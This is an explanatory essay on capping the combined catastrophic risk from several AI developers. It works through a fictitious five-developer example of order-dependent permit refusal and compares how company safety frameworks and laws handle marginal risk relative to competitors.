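# Limits on the total risk from many AI developers, and whether the newest one is fairly refused

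## What a shared limit is, and why the last applicant is refused

A shared limit is a ceiling on the total danger that a group of companies may create. Air pollution is a familiar example, because many factories emit into the same air and people nearby breathe the sum. AI raises a similar problem because several companies now build systems that could help cause the same kind of damage. If criminals use an AI model to carry out a large cyberattack or start an epidemic, the victims suffer the same harm whichever company built the model.

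A *shared harm* is one kind of damage whose risk several developers' systems each increase. A developer's *contribution* is the risk of that harm that an assessor attributes to its deployments over a stated period, such as a year. An *aggregate limit*, or cap, is a ceiling on all developers' combined contributions.

A regulator worried about a shared harm could limit the total risk from all developers, the risk from each developer, or only the risk that a new system adds to what already exists. The choice matters a great deal to a company that arrives late.

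### Limits on each developer, on additions and on the total

The simplest limit applies to each developer separately. In its 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring every frontier AI company to incur less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by third-party assessors. The group derived that number from a total. It supposed that regulation could lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China, assumed three frontier companies, and calculated an average of roughly 1% a month.

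The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that there are three companies. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this ceiling for a single lab and explains how monthly risks build up. A hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, and a cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), here about 11%. The same formula works for several companies if their risks are independent. The AI Futures Project puts the dangerous stretch of development at 18 months at full speed. Over that time, three companies at 1% a month accumulate a hazard of 0.54, which is a 42% chance of takeover. A fourth company at the same limit raises the chance to 51%, and a fifth to 59%, even though every company obeys the rule.

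Other proposals also apply limits to each company or model separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls for common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring, so that outsiders can compare companies. It also quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, not just one. But a common threshold still applies to each company separately, so five companies just inside it are still five sources of risk. A draft US bill that Anthropic supports applies to each model separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, a federal judge could halt a release if the model posed a risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or injuring more than 50 people. As the article describes it, the test doesn't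 take into account how many other models already fall just short of the same threshold.

A limit on *marginal risk* restricts how much risk a system adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and contrasts it with absolute risk, the total amount. In an example from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

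Williams and colleagues list several baselines from which a rise in risk could be measured: human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Several companies' safety policies leave room for the comparison with competitors. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts the options into two kinds: a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A post-AI baseline can favor later developers. An attacker who already has four capable models to choose from may gain little from a fifth, so the fifth developer can report a small marginal risk. Under a cap on total risk, however, the fifth developer may be refused because the first four models have already used up the limit.

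A marginal limit is weak because small additions add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that shifting baselines may allow absolute risk to grow undetected across the field. The online essay *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that the world has only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's marginal risk should, naively, be smaller than the total by a factor of only three to ten. This estimate is rough and ignores how unequal developers are, but it weakens the claim that one company's share is negligible.

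An aggregate limit caps the combined risk from all developers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, but it has individual developers set a tolerance and commit to staying under it. If five developers each took 1% to be what society accepts, and each used all of it, the total would be about 5%. To keep the total at 1%, someone has to track the risk from all five together.

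### Five developers under one cap

Suppose a regulator caps the total risk of one harm from all AI developers, say a cyberattack above a fixed level of damage, at 1.00% a year. Developers A, B, C and D already operate, and developer E now applies to do so.

| Developer | Contribution (% a year) | Users (millions) | Contribution per 100 million users | Total of the other four (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
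| A | 0.40 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.30 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.15 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

All these figures are fictitious, and real ones would be far less exact. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. Adding the percentages is also a simplification, but it introduces little error when the risks are small and independent.

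A *permit* is the regulator's permission to deploy, here up to a stated contribution. A, B, C and D are the *incumbents* because they obtained their permits before E applied. Their contributions total 0.95%, which leaves 0.05% of *headroom*, the unused part of the 1.00% cap. E needs 0.10%, which would bring the total to 1.05%, so the regulator turns E down. Deciding on the combined burden of all sources, rather than on the applicant's alone, is called *cumulative-impact permitting*.

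E's own record does not explain the refusal. E contributes as much risk as D. Per user, it contributes the same risk as A and less than the other three incumbents. C, for example, has half as many users as E but contributes 50% more risk. If E replaced D, the total would stay at 0.95% and the permitted developers would serve 750 million users instead of 700 million, assuming that nobody uses more than one of them.

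Either of the other kinds of limit would have admitted E. A ceiling on each developer that is high enough to admit A, at 0.40%, is four times what E needs. A marginal limit of 0.10 percentage points for each new developer would also admit E and every later applicant like it. After ten such developers, the total would be 1.95%, nearly double the cap, without any of them breaching the marginal limit. This is a strong reason to cap the total, though doing so means refusing E.

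### Order decides

E pushes the total over the limit because its 0.10 is more than the remaining 0.05. Any other developer in the table would also push the total over if it came last, so this doesn't show that E is especially dangerous.

If the companies apply in the order A, B, C, D, E, the first four bring the running total to 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, and the regulator refuses E because it would take the total to 1.05. If the same companies apply with the same systems in reverse order, E, D, C and B bring the total to 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.65. The regulator then refuses A, whose contribution of 0.40 is four times E's, because it would take the total to 1.05.

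Whatever the order, the first four applicants get permits and the fifth is refused. The last column of the table shows that any four of the developers fit under the cap, since the largest total for four is 0.95%, but all five together exceed it. The developers can apply in 120 different orders, and each comes last in 24 of them. If every order were equally likely, each developer would have a one-in-five chance of refusal, whether its risk is 0.40%, like A's, or 0.10%, like D's and E's.

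The contributions sum to *S*, the cap is *L*, and the smallest single contribution is *m*. If *S* is greater than *L* but *S* − *m* is not, only the last applicant is refused, whatever the order of applications. Here *S* − *L* is 0.05 and *m* is 0.10, so the condition holds with a margin of 0.05.

Outside that range, size also begins to matter. If the cap is lowered to 0.90% and the order is still A, B, C, D, E, the first three use 0.85% and the regulator has to refuse both D and E. In the reverse order, it refuses only A. A small applicant can also get a permit where a larger one cannot. If E had halved its contribution to 0.05%, it would have filled the headroom exactly and received its permit under the original cap. An applicant's danger therefore matters under an aggregate limit, but the regulator weighs it against the headroom, which depends on who came earlier. No one compares the applicant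 with the incumbents.

An incumbent can end up in E's position too, because the "last" applicant is in practice the last to ask for more room. If A wanted to release a stronger model that would raise its contribution from 0.40% to 0.46%, the total would rise to 1.01%, and a regulator who applied the cap consistently would have to refuse the increase.

Pollution law has an example of such a limit. In parts of the United States with clean air, the Clean Air Act allows the concentration of certain pollutants to rise above a baseline by no more than a fixed amount, called the increment. In 2006 Stensvaag, in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, described a permit under this programme as permission to use up "a fixed and shrinking resource". The first applicant in an area ordinarily has to show only that its own emissions fit within the increment. Each later applicant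 must work out how much of the increment is left and show that its emissions fit within that. The federal Environmental Protection Agency defaulted to first come, first served, and once the increment has run out the authorities may deny a permit. Stensvaag wrote that such denials could be expected one day in some areas, so his account explains the rule but doesn't show how often permits are denied.

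The *last-entrant problem* arises when the newest applicant is refused because earlier applicants have filled the cap, even if the newest is no more dangerous than they are. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established legal term. Stensvaag writes of "first" and "subsequent" applicants.

*Grandfathering* means letting incumbents keep rights or looser rules because they were there first. The regulator in the example does this when it turns E away without reopening the permits of A, B, C and D. The clean-air programme does it more openly. Emissions from plants that already existed on the baseline date form part of the baseline and use up none of the increment, although later increases at those plants can count against it. An *offset* is a reduction in someone else's contribution that a newcomer secures to make room for its own. E would need an offset of only 0.05%, because the other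 half of its 0.10% is already free. A could provide this by cutting its contribution by an eighth, from 0.40% to 0.35%. Stensvaag notes that a later applicant under the clean-air rules may likewise try to induce an existing plant to reduce its emissions.

### The order of the designer's decisions

Anyone who designs a shared limit has to begin with the total. Choosing it means deciding how much danger is acceptable and also, perhaps unknowingly, how many of these developers may operate. A cap of 1.05% instead of 1.00% would have admitted E.

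The next part is the ledger, a record of how much each developer contributes to the total risk. E's case depends on 0.05 of a percentage point, so an assessor who overestimated A's contribution by that much would have shut E out by mistake. The AI Futures Project would give several third-party assessors employee-level access to each company and take a weighted average of their estimates. It is doubtful that any such estimate could be accurate enough to decide a case as close as E's.

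Once the regulator has a total and a ledger, it can divide the allowed risk among developers. One rule is order of arrival, which often applies by default. If each developer instead received an equal share of 0.20%, E would be well within its share, while A and B would both exceed theirs.

Under any rule, there may be no room for a newcomer, and the regulator must then decide whether to refuse it outright, let it wait, or let it proceed with an offset. If the incumbents' permits never expire or shrink, the order in which companies applied in the first year will determine who may operate in every later year. If the permits can shrink, A needs to know on what terms before it builds a service for 400 million people that depends on one.

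## Checking what the present rules limit

No rule in force appears to cap the total risk from all AI developers. The leading companies have safety policies for their own models, and under the laws they say they follow, each company also judges its own models. Many of the policies do mention competitors, mostly to explain when a company may relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker.

### Anthropic's promise and why it changed

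Until 2026 Anthropic promised, with one exception, to limit its own risk whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and colleagues report that from October 2024 the exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal account, adds that the company could always revise the policy, although outsiders easily got the impression that it was binding.

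Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no developer can make the world safe by acting alone. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

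The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry and can't promise to follow alone. The recommendations are meant to keep catastrophic risk low across the industry, but none of them limits the total risk from all developers. Under each one, a developer should make a strong argument about its own systems. At the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

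Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports on its policy page as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, so the total covers only one company. If A in the five-developer example published such reports, a regulator could learn about A's 0.40% but would still have to find the other 0.55% elsewhere.

Anthropic's procedure for marginal-risk arguments is the closest it comes to a duty to report on the combined risk from all developers. The procedure applies when the company concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk industry-wide, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is relatively low. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public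 and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Readers would learn that Anthropic considers the total risk high, but the company doesn't have to put a number on it, and no developer has to stop when it reaches a certain level.

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

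- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
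- If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have probably helped speed up AI progress dramatically. A model that helped people make biological weapons but met neither condition would not trigger either commitment to delay.

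Neither commitment covers the case in which a competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, because it isn't alone in the lead and can't say that all its competitors have strong protections. Total risk is likely to be highest in this case. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but it would make that decision itself.

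### When one company's restraint raises the total

Anthropic's argument is good under some conditions, and the five-developer example helps to show which. Developer A has the lowest risk per user of the four incumbents. Suppose A withdraws its service out of caution, and each remaining developer's risk grows in proportion to its users. The total risk then depends on where A's 400 million users go.

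| What A's users do | Risk added at other developers (% a year) | New total (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All stop using such systems | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Half move to B, half stop | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| All move to B | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| All move to C | 1.20 | 1.75 |

The total risk was 0.95% before A withdrew. A's caution raises the total risk if more than two-thirds of its users move to B. If they move to C, whose risk per user is three times A's, the threshold is one-third.

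This gives A a reason to stay in the market, but not much reason to weaken its safeguards. If A stayed and let its risk per user rise to B's level, its contribution would go from 0.40% to 0.60% and the total would again be 1.15%, the same as if A had left and all its users had gone to B. Weaker safeguards would help only if the stronger ones were so expensive or irritating that they drove many users to a more dangerous competitor.

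An aggregate limit would solve part of the problem. Under the 1.00% cap, A's withdrawal would leave 0.45% of headroom, so B could take on 300 million of A's users before it had to stop. A could then be cautious without worrying that its competitors would push the total over the limit. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. But it imagines them judging whether each developer's safety argument is adequate, which is different from keeping the total risk below a cap.

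In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British research group where Williams works, argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic's prediction that it can't rely on other developers would become partly self-fulfilling.

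### What OpenAI and others allow themselves

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, according to Williams and colleagues. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, and some of the six frameworks are much vaguer than others.

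OpenAI sets out its conditions in the most detail. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and "Critical" capability if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one of these areas if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

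Of these, the condition about overall risk comes closest to limiting the total, but it restricts only changes to it. If the total were 5% a year and OpenAI's decision left it at 5%, the company would meet the condition. "Meaningfully" also has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI makes the assessment.

In its ordinary decisions, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group looks at which of those models have crossed the capability thresholds and at any public evidence of their safeguards. A regulator would need roughly this information to start a ledger, although OpenAI uses it only for decisions about its own deployment.

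These conditions may not last. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to outside customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for that model's capabilities and access, so it still assesses one model at a time.

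In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. As Williams and colleagues note, it removed that line in September 2025, but it kept the option of adjusting security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also wrote that its security recommendations would have limited social value unless the entire field applied them, which is the same collective action problem as Anthropic's.

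Meta's framework of February 2025 has an unusual test, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this in practice. Read literally, the test would count neither model as critical if two companies released equally capable models and an attacker could use either one. The attack would still be possible without one of them, even though it would be impossible if neither were available.

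Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. A worker has worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped to cause. An AI company's safety policy may likewise excuse a risk because careless competitors would create it anyway, but that argument may carry less weight in court.

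Microsoft and Amazon are less specific. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond other public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Williams and colleagues think these tools might include competitors' models, but the wording is ambiguous.

### Laws, codes and proposals

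California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for developers to document how they manage severe risks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both. The company described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

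OpenAI defines the risks it must manage under these rules to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the risk left after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. Its assessments may draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models, so it could learn something about competitors, but it is still assessing whether the risk from one model is acceptable.

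The EU rules are ambiguous about whether a company may justify weaker protections by comparing its model with a competitor's. According to Williams and colleagues, the code seems to permit this for security measures, such as protection against theft, when the competitor's model is open. This makes some sense, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when an equally capable one is free to download. It is less clear whether a company may relax safety measures, such as refusals of dangerous requests, for the same reason.

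METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has written a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security (METR, 2025). The template's headings for risk assessment include identifying risks, analyzing them, deciding whether to accept them, and comparing a model with "similarly safe or safer models". None of these headings refers to the combined risk from several developers.

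This is only indirect evidence about the law. A company's compliance document describes the company's own duties, and might well leave out a regulator's duty, such as adding up the risk from all developers. Anyone claiming that no AI law requires a check on the total risk should look for such a duty in the text of the California act, the EU code, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Recent proposals go further than these rules in some ways. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists among them mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside each company, safety thresholds, a waiting period before companies use new models to build their successors, and independent testing with government power to block unsafe models. The Business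 Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called the same day for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

A government that could block a model would have the power to enforce a limit on total risk. But under Amodei's proposals, as Common Dreams describes them, it would block a model because that model was unsafe, not because earlier developers had already brought total risk to the limit.

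### How comparisons with competitors can raise the total

Williams and colleagues describe three steps in judging whether a company can relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. The company has to establish that the competitor's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold, that the model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

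Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, Anthropic would have to rely largely on public claims, which may exaggerate the model's performance or come from tests that aren't comparable.

The second step has a different problem, which is that companies may keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who only observes a model's behavior may not notice them all. A company could therefore underestimate its competitor's protections and lower its own below them. Commercial pressure makes this mistake more tempting because safeguards cost money and take time.

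The third step is the hardest, because it depends on what dangerous users would do. If they would all have used the competitor's model with the same success, a developer that relaxes its own safeguards may add little risk. But some may not know about the competitor's model or may find it harder to use. Accidents are also likely to increase with the number of people exposed to a careless system.

Williams and colleagues argue that these comparisons could erode safety even if companies carried out all three steps perfectly. They describe one way this could happen suddenly and another way it could happen gradually.

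The sudden version is a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the rest lower theirs to stay competitive. In the five-developer example, suppose C doubles its risk from 0.30% to 0.60% per 100 million users. C has only 50 million users, so its contribution rises from 0.15% to 0.30% and the total rises from 0.95% to 1.10%, which is already slightly over the cap.

Now A, B and D relax their own safeguards until they reach 0.50% per 100 million users. All three are still more protective than C. But A now contributes 2.00%, B 1.00% and D 0.25%, which brings the total to 3.55%. The companies that followed C have added more than sixteen times as much risk as C did.

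OpenAI's conditions are supposed to prevent this. Under them, A could not follow C merely by staying slightly safer than C. It would also have to judge that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. The protection then depends on that judgment, which is the third and hardest step. If A wrongly assumed that all its dangerous users would otherwise go to C, it could conclude that it had met every condition and still quintuple its own contribution to the risk.

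Developers can also exceed the cap gradually, without any of them defecting. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up. Suppose each of the four incumbents lets its contribution rise by a tenth, thinking the change too small to matter. The increases are 0.04, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.01 percentage points, which together raise the total from 0.95% to 1.045%, above the cap. If all four do this eight times, the total passes 2%.

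These examples show that erosion is possible under such rules, but they aren't evidence that it has happened. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Gradual erosion would be hard to detect, though, because each company would see its own small increase and no one has the job of adding the increases together. Williams and colleagues consider gradual erosion especially plausible when no regulator monitors the total.

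### The baseline decides whom a rule favors

The pre-AI and post-AI baselines that Alaga and Chen distinguished in 2025 both appear in company policies. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons partly by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Both baselines stay fixed when competitors release new models, whereas Microsoft's moves because it consists of the open models currently available.

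A company can use both kinds of baseline. Anthropic compares a model's capabilities with those of 2023, but when deciding whether to release it, the company may also consider the risk from today's competitors. So it could report that a model is dangerous by 2023 standards and argue in the same document that releasing it adds little to the existing danger.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline as a trade-off. A fixed baseline is consistent and gives clear benchmarks, but it could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards. That is a real disadvantage for the developer, but a moving baseline can hide growth in the total risk.

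European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues contrast the AI policies with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Comparing new systems with the best existing one tends to raise standards over time, whereas the clauses in AI policies mostly apply when a competitor is less safe, and then they let standards fall.

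The total increase in risk can still be calculated when the baseline moves, if someone keeps all the figures. Let *R*₀ be the risk before any of the developers arrives and *R*ₖ the risk after the *k*th one has. The marginal risk of the *k*th developer is *R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁. Adding these differences for all *n* developers gives *R*ₙ − *R*₀, the total increase in risk. This works only if the measurements are accurate and someone records any change in a developer's risk after it arrives. Under the present policies, each company would make its own comparison at a time of its choosing, and nobody is responsible for adding up the results.

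The choice of baseline also makes arriving early a disadvantage instead of an advantage. On a literal reading of Meta's test, the first model that makes an attack possible counts as critical, because the attack couldn't happen without it. But an equally dangerous model from a second company doesn't count as critical, because the first model is already available.

The same thing can happen to A and E. Suppose that a regulator limits each developer's marginal risk to 0.10 percentage points, measured against the models already on the market. If A arrives first, there are no other models, so its marginal risk is the full 0.40 and the regulator refuses it. Suppose instead that A, B, C and D are all on the market when E applies, and that four-fifths of the risk attributed to E would exist anyway through the other models. E's marginal risk is then 0.02, and the regulator admits it. With the same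 order of arrival, the cap would admit A and refuse E.

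## Choosing the harm and setting the total

To avoid such shifting comparisons, a regulator has to fix in advance the kind of harm, the period and the list of developers that the cap covers. Changing any of these in the five-developer example could change every figure in the ledger, including the 0.05% of headroom on which E's case depends.

### Defining the harm

Koessler and colleagues start from risk scenarios, the paths that lead from something a model can do to damage. The designer of a limit groups these by type of damage, such as deaths or financial losses, and perhaps also by route, such as cyberattacks or biological attacks. A wider group covers more of the overall risk, so it calls for a higher limit. For example, American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. A single limit of 100 in a million for all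 three later replaced them. The new limit is close to the sum of the old ones, but a launch with more toxic risk could now pass if it had less risk from debris.

If the group of harms is too wide, nobody can compare the developers' contributions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. One of their categories covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An assessor would need very different evidence to judge how much one model helps with malware and how much another helps with toxins. Saeri and colleagues also write that AI help in making a biological weapon plausibly belongs both in this category and in one for dangerous capabilities. This overlap matters little in a survey, but a regulator with a cap for each category might count the same contribution twice.

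Very narrow definitions have the opposite problem. If a regulator split cyberattacks into ten independent types and capped each at 1% a year, the chance of at least one attack could reach 9.6%. Someone would then need a rule for combining the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies' safety frameworks often have no such rule or leave it implicit.

For the example, a usable definition might be a single cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in losses, carried out with material help that a developer's model gave during the year. The harm then counts toward the year in which the model helped, even if the attack happens later. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm that occurs within 12 months, which fits companies' yearly planning, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the period. Counting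 from the date of the help includes such cases, though assessors have to forecast further ahead.

The definition also has to account for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes, in percentage points. If AI raises the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 10.5%, that increase uses half of a 1.00% cap. An increase from 0.1% to 0.105% is proportionally the same but uses only 1/200 of the cap.

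### Deciding which developers count

A regulator might want to exempt small contributors, because assessing them is expensive. Suppose it exempts every developer whose contribution is 0.1% a year or less, and twelve developers are exactly at that limit. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes the harm in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. The exempt developers alone would exceed the 1.00% cap.

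With any threshold for each developer, the total risk depends on how many developers there are. To keep the total for twelve equal developers at 1.00%, the regulator would have to limit each to about 0.084%, and lower that limit if a thirteenth joined. In the five-developer example, an exemption at 0.10% would remove both D and E from the ledger. E would get its permit, but the actual total would still be 1.05%. It would be better to save money by entering a standard amount of risk in the ledger for each small developer, without a full assessment, so that they still count toward the total.

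The regulator also has to decide when to start counting a developer toward the total. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Counting only from public release would miss any harm these systems cause earlier. The regulator must also decide how to count companies that adapt another developer's model. If one of them removes the model's safeguards, the regulator must assign the added risk either to that company or to the original developer, but not to both.

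### How much risk to allow

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries, but the limits AI regulators might copy mostly apply to a single activity or site.

In US aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If flying grew from 10 million to 100 million flight-hours a year, failures at exactly that rate would rise from an average of one a century to one a decade, with no change in the standard. British nuclear regulation also sets limits for each plant. It treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and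 broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI regulator could borrow a limit from either industry for a single developer, but would still have to choose a limit on the total risk from all developers.

The standards also vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The example's cap of 1.00% is 10,000 times the most lenient standard. That might be defensible for an attack that only costs money, but it would look reckless for one that killed 1,000 people.

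The present risk may be far above such standards. On average, Saeri and colleagues' expert panel gave a 21.0% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, over five years if governments and companies carried on as before. With pragmatic precautions, the estimate was 12%. If the risk is the same every year, these figures come to about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. If a regulator took them literally and set an annual cap of 1.00%, existing contributors would have to cut their total by about 60%, even after taking the precautions, before the regulator could consider a newcomer.

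I would not use these figures to set a cap, and Saeri and colleagues do not either. They describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

The category also includes autonomous weapons, which may have little to do with the developers under the cap, and panel members may have imagined different precautions. The survey is better evidence that the present total deserves attention than for any particular limit.

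Regulators can also set the total by weighing benefits, which the other methods leave out. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit per expected death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may miss benefits such as scientific advances. This method would also make the cap unstable. E serves 100 million people at the same risk per user as A, so a regulator who accepted A's ratio of benefit to risk would have a reason to raise the cap for E, and then for every similar applicant.

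*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to the more basic problem that AI companies mostly define what is acceptable by a model's capabilities. These show that a harm is possible, but often not how likely it is. A and C could both pass the same capability threshold even though A has eight times as many users. A regulator can't add two "High" ratings and compare the sum with a cap.

Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Refusing E over 0.05 of a percentage point would go against that advice. Many industries instead use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and companies must reduce risk between the two limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the lower limit in the example were 0.80%, the total would have passed it when C arrived,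 and A, B and C would have had to look for reductions long before E applied.

### Counting something easier than risk

A regulator could avoid some of these estimates by capping something easier to count. The most developed option is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after it is trained or even released, but can find out about its compute beforehand.

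A cap on the industry's total compute would be easier to check than a cap on risk, but it would control risk poorly. If researchers learned to train equally capable models with half the compute, developers could train twice as many under the same cap. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for his proposals. A compute cap also wouldn't account for safeguards, since a developer that removed all its protections against misuse would use no more of the cap than before. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute only as a first filter, to find the models that need a closer look.

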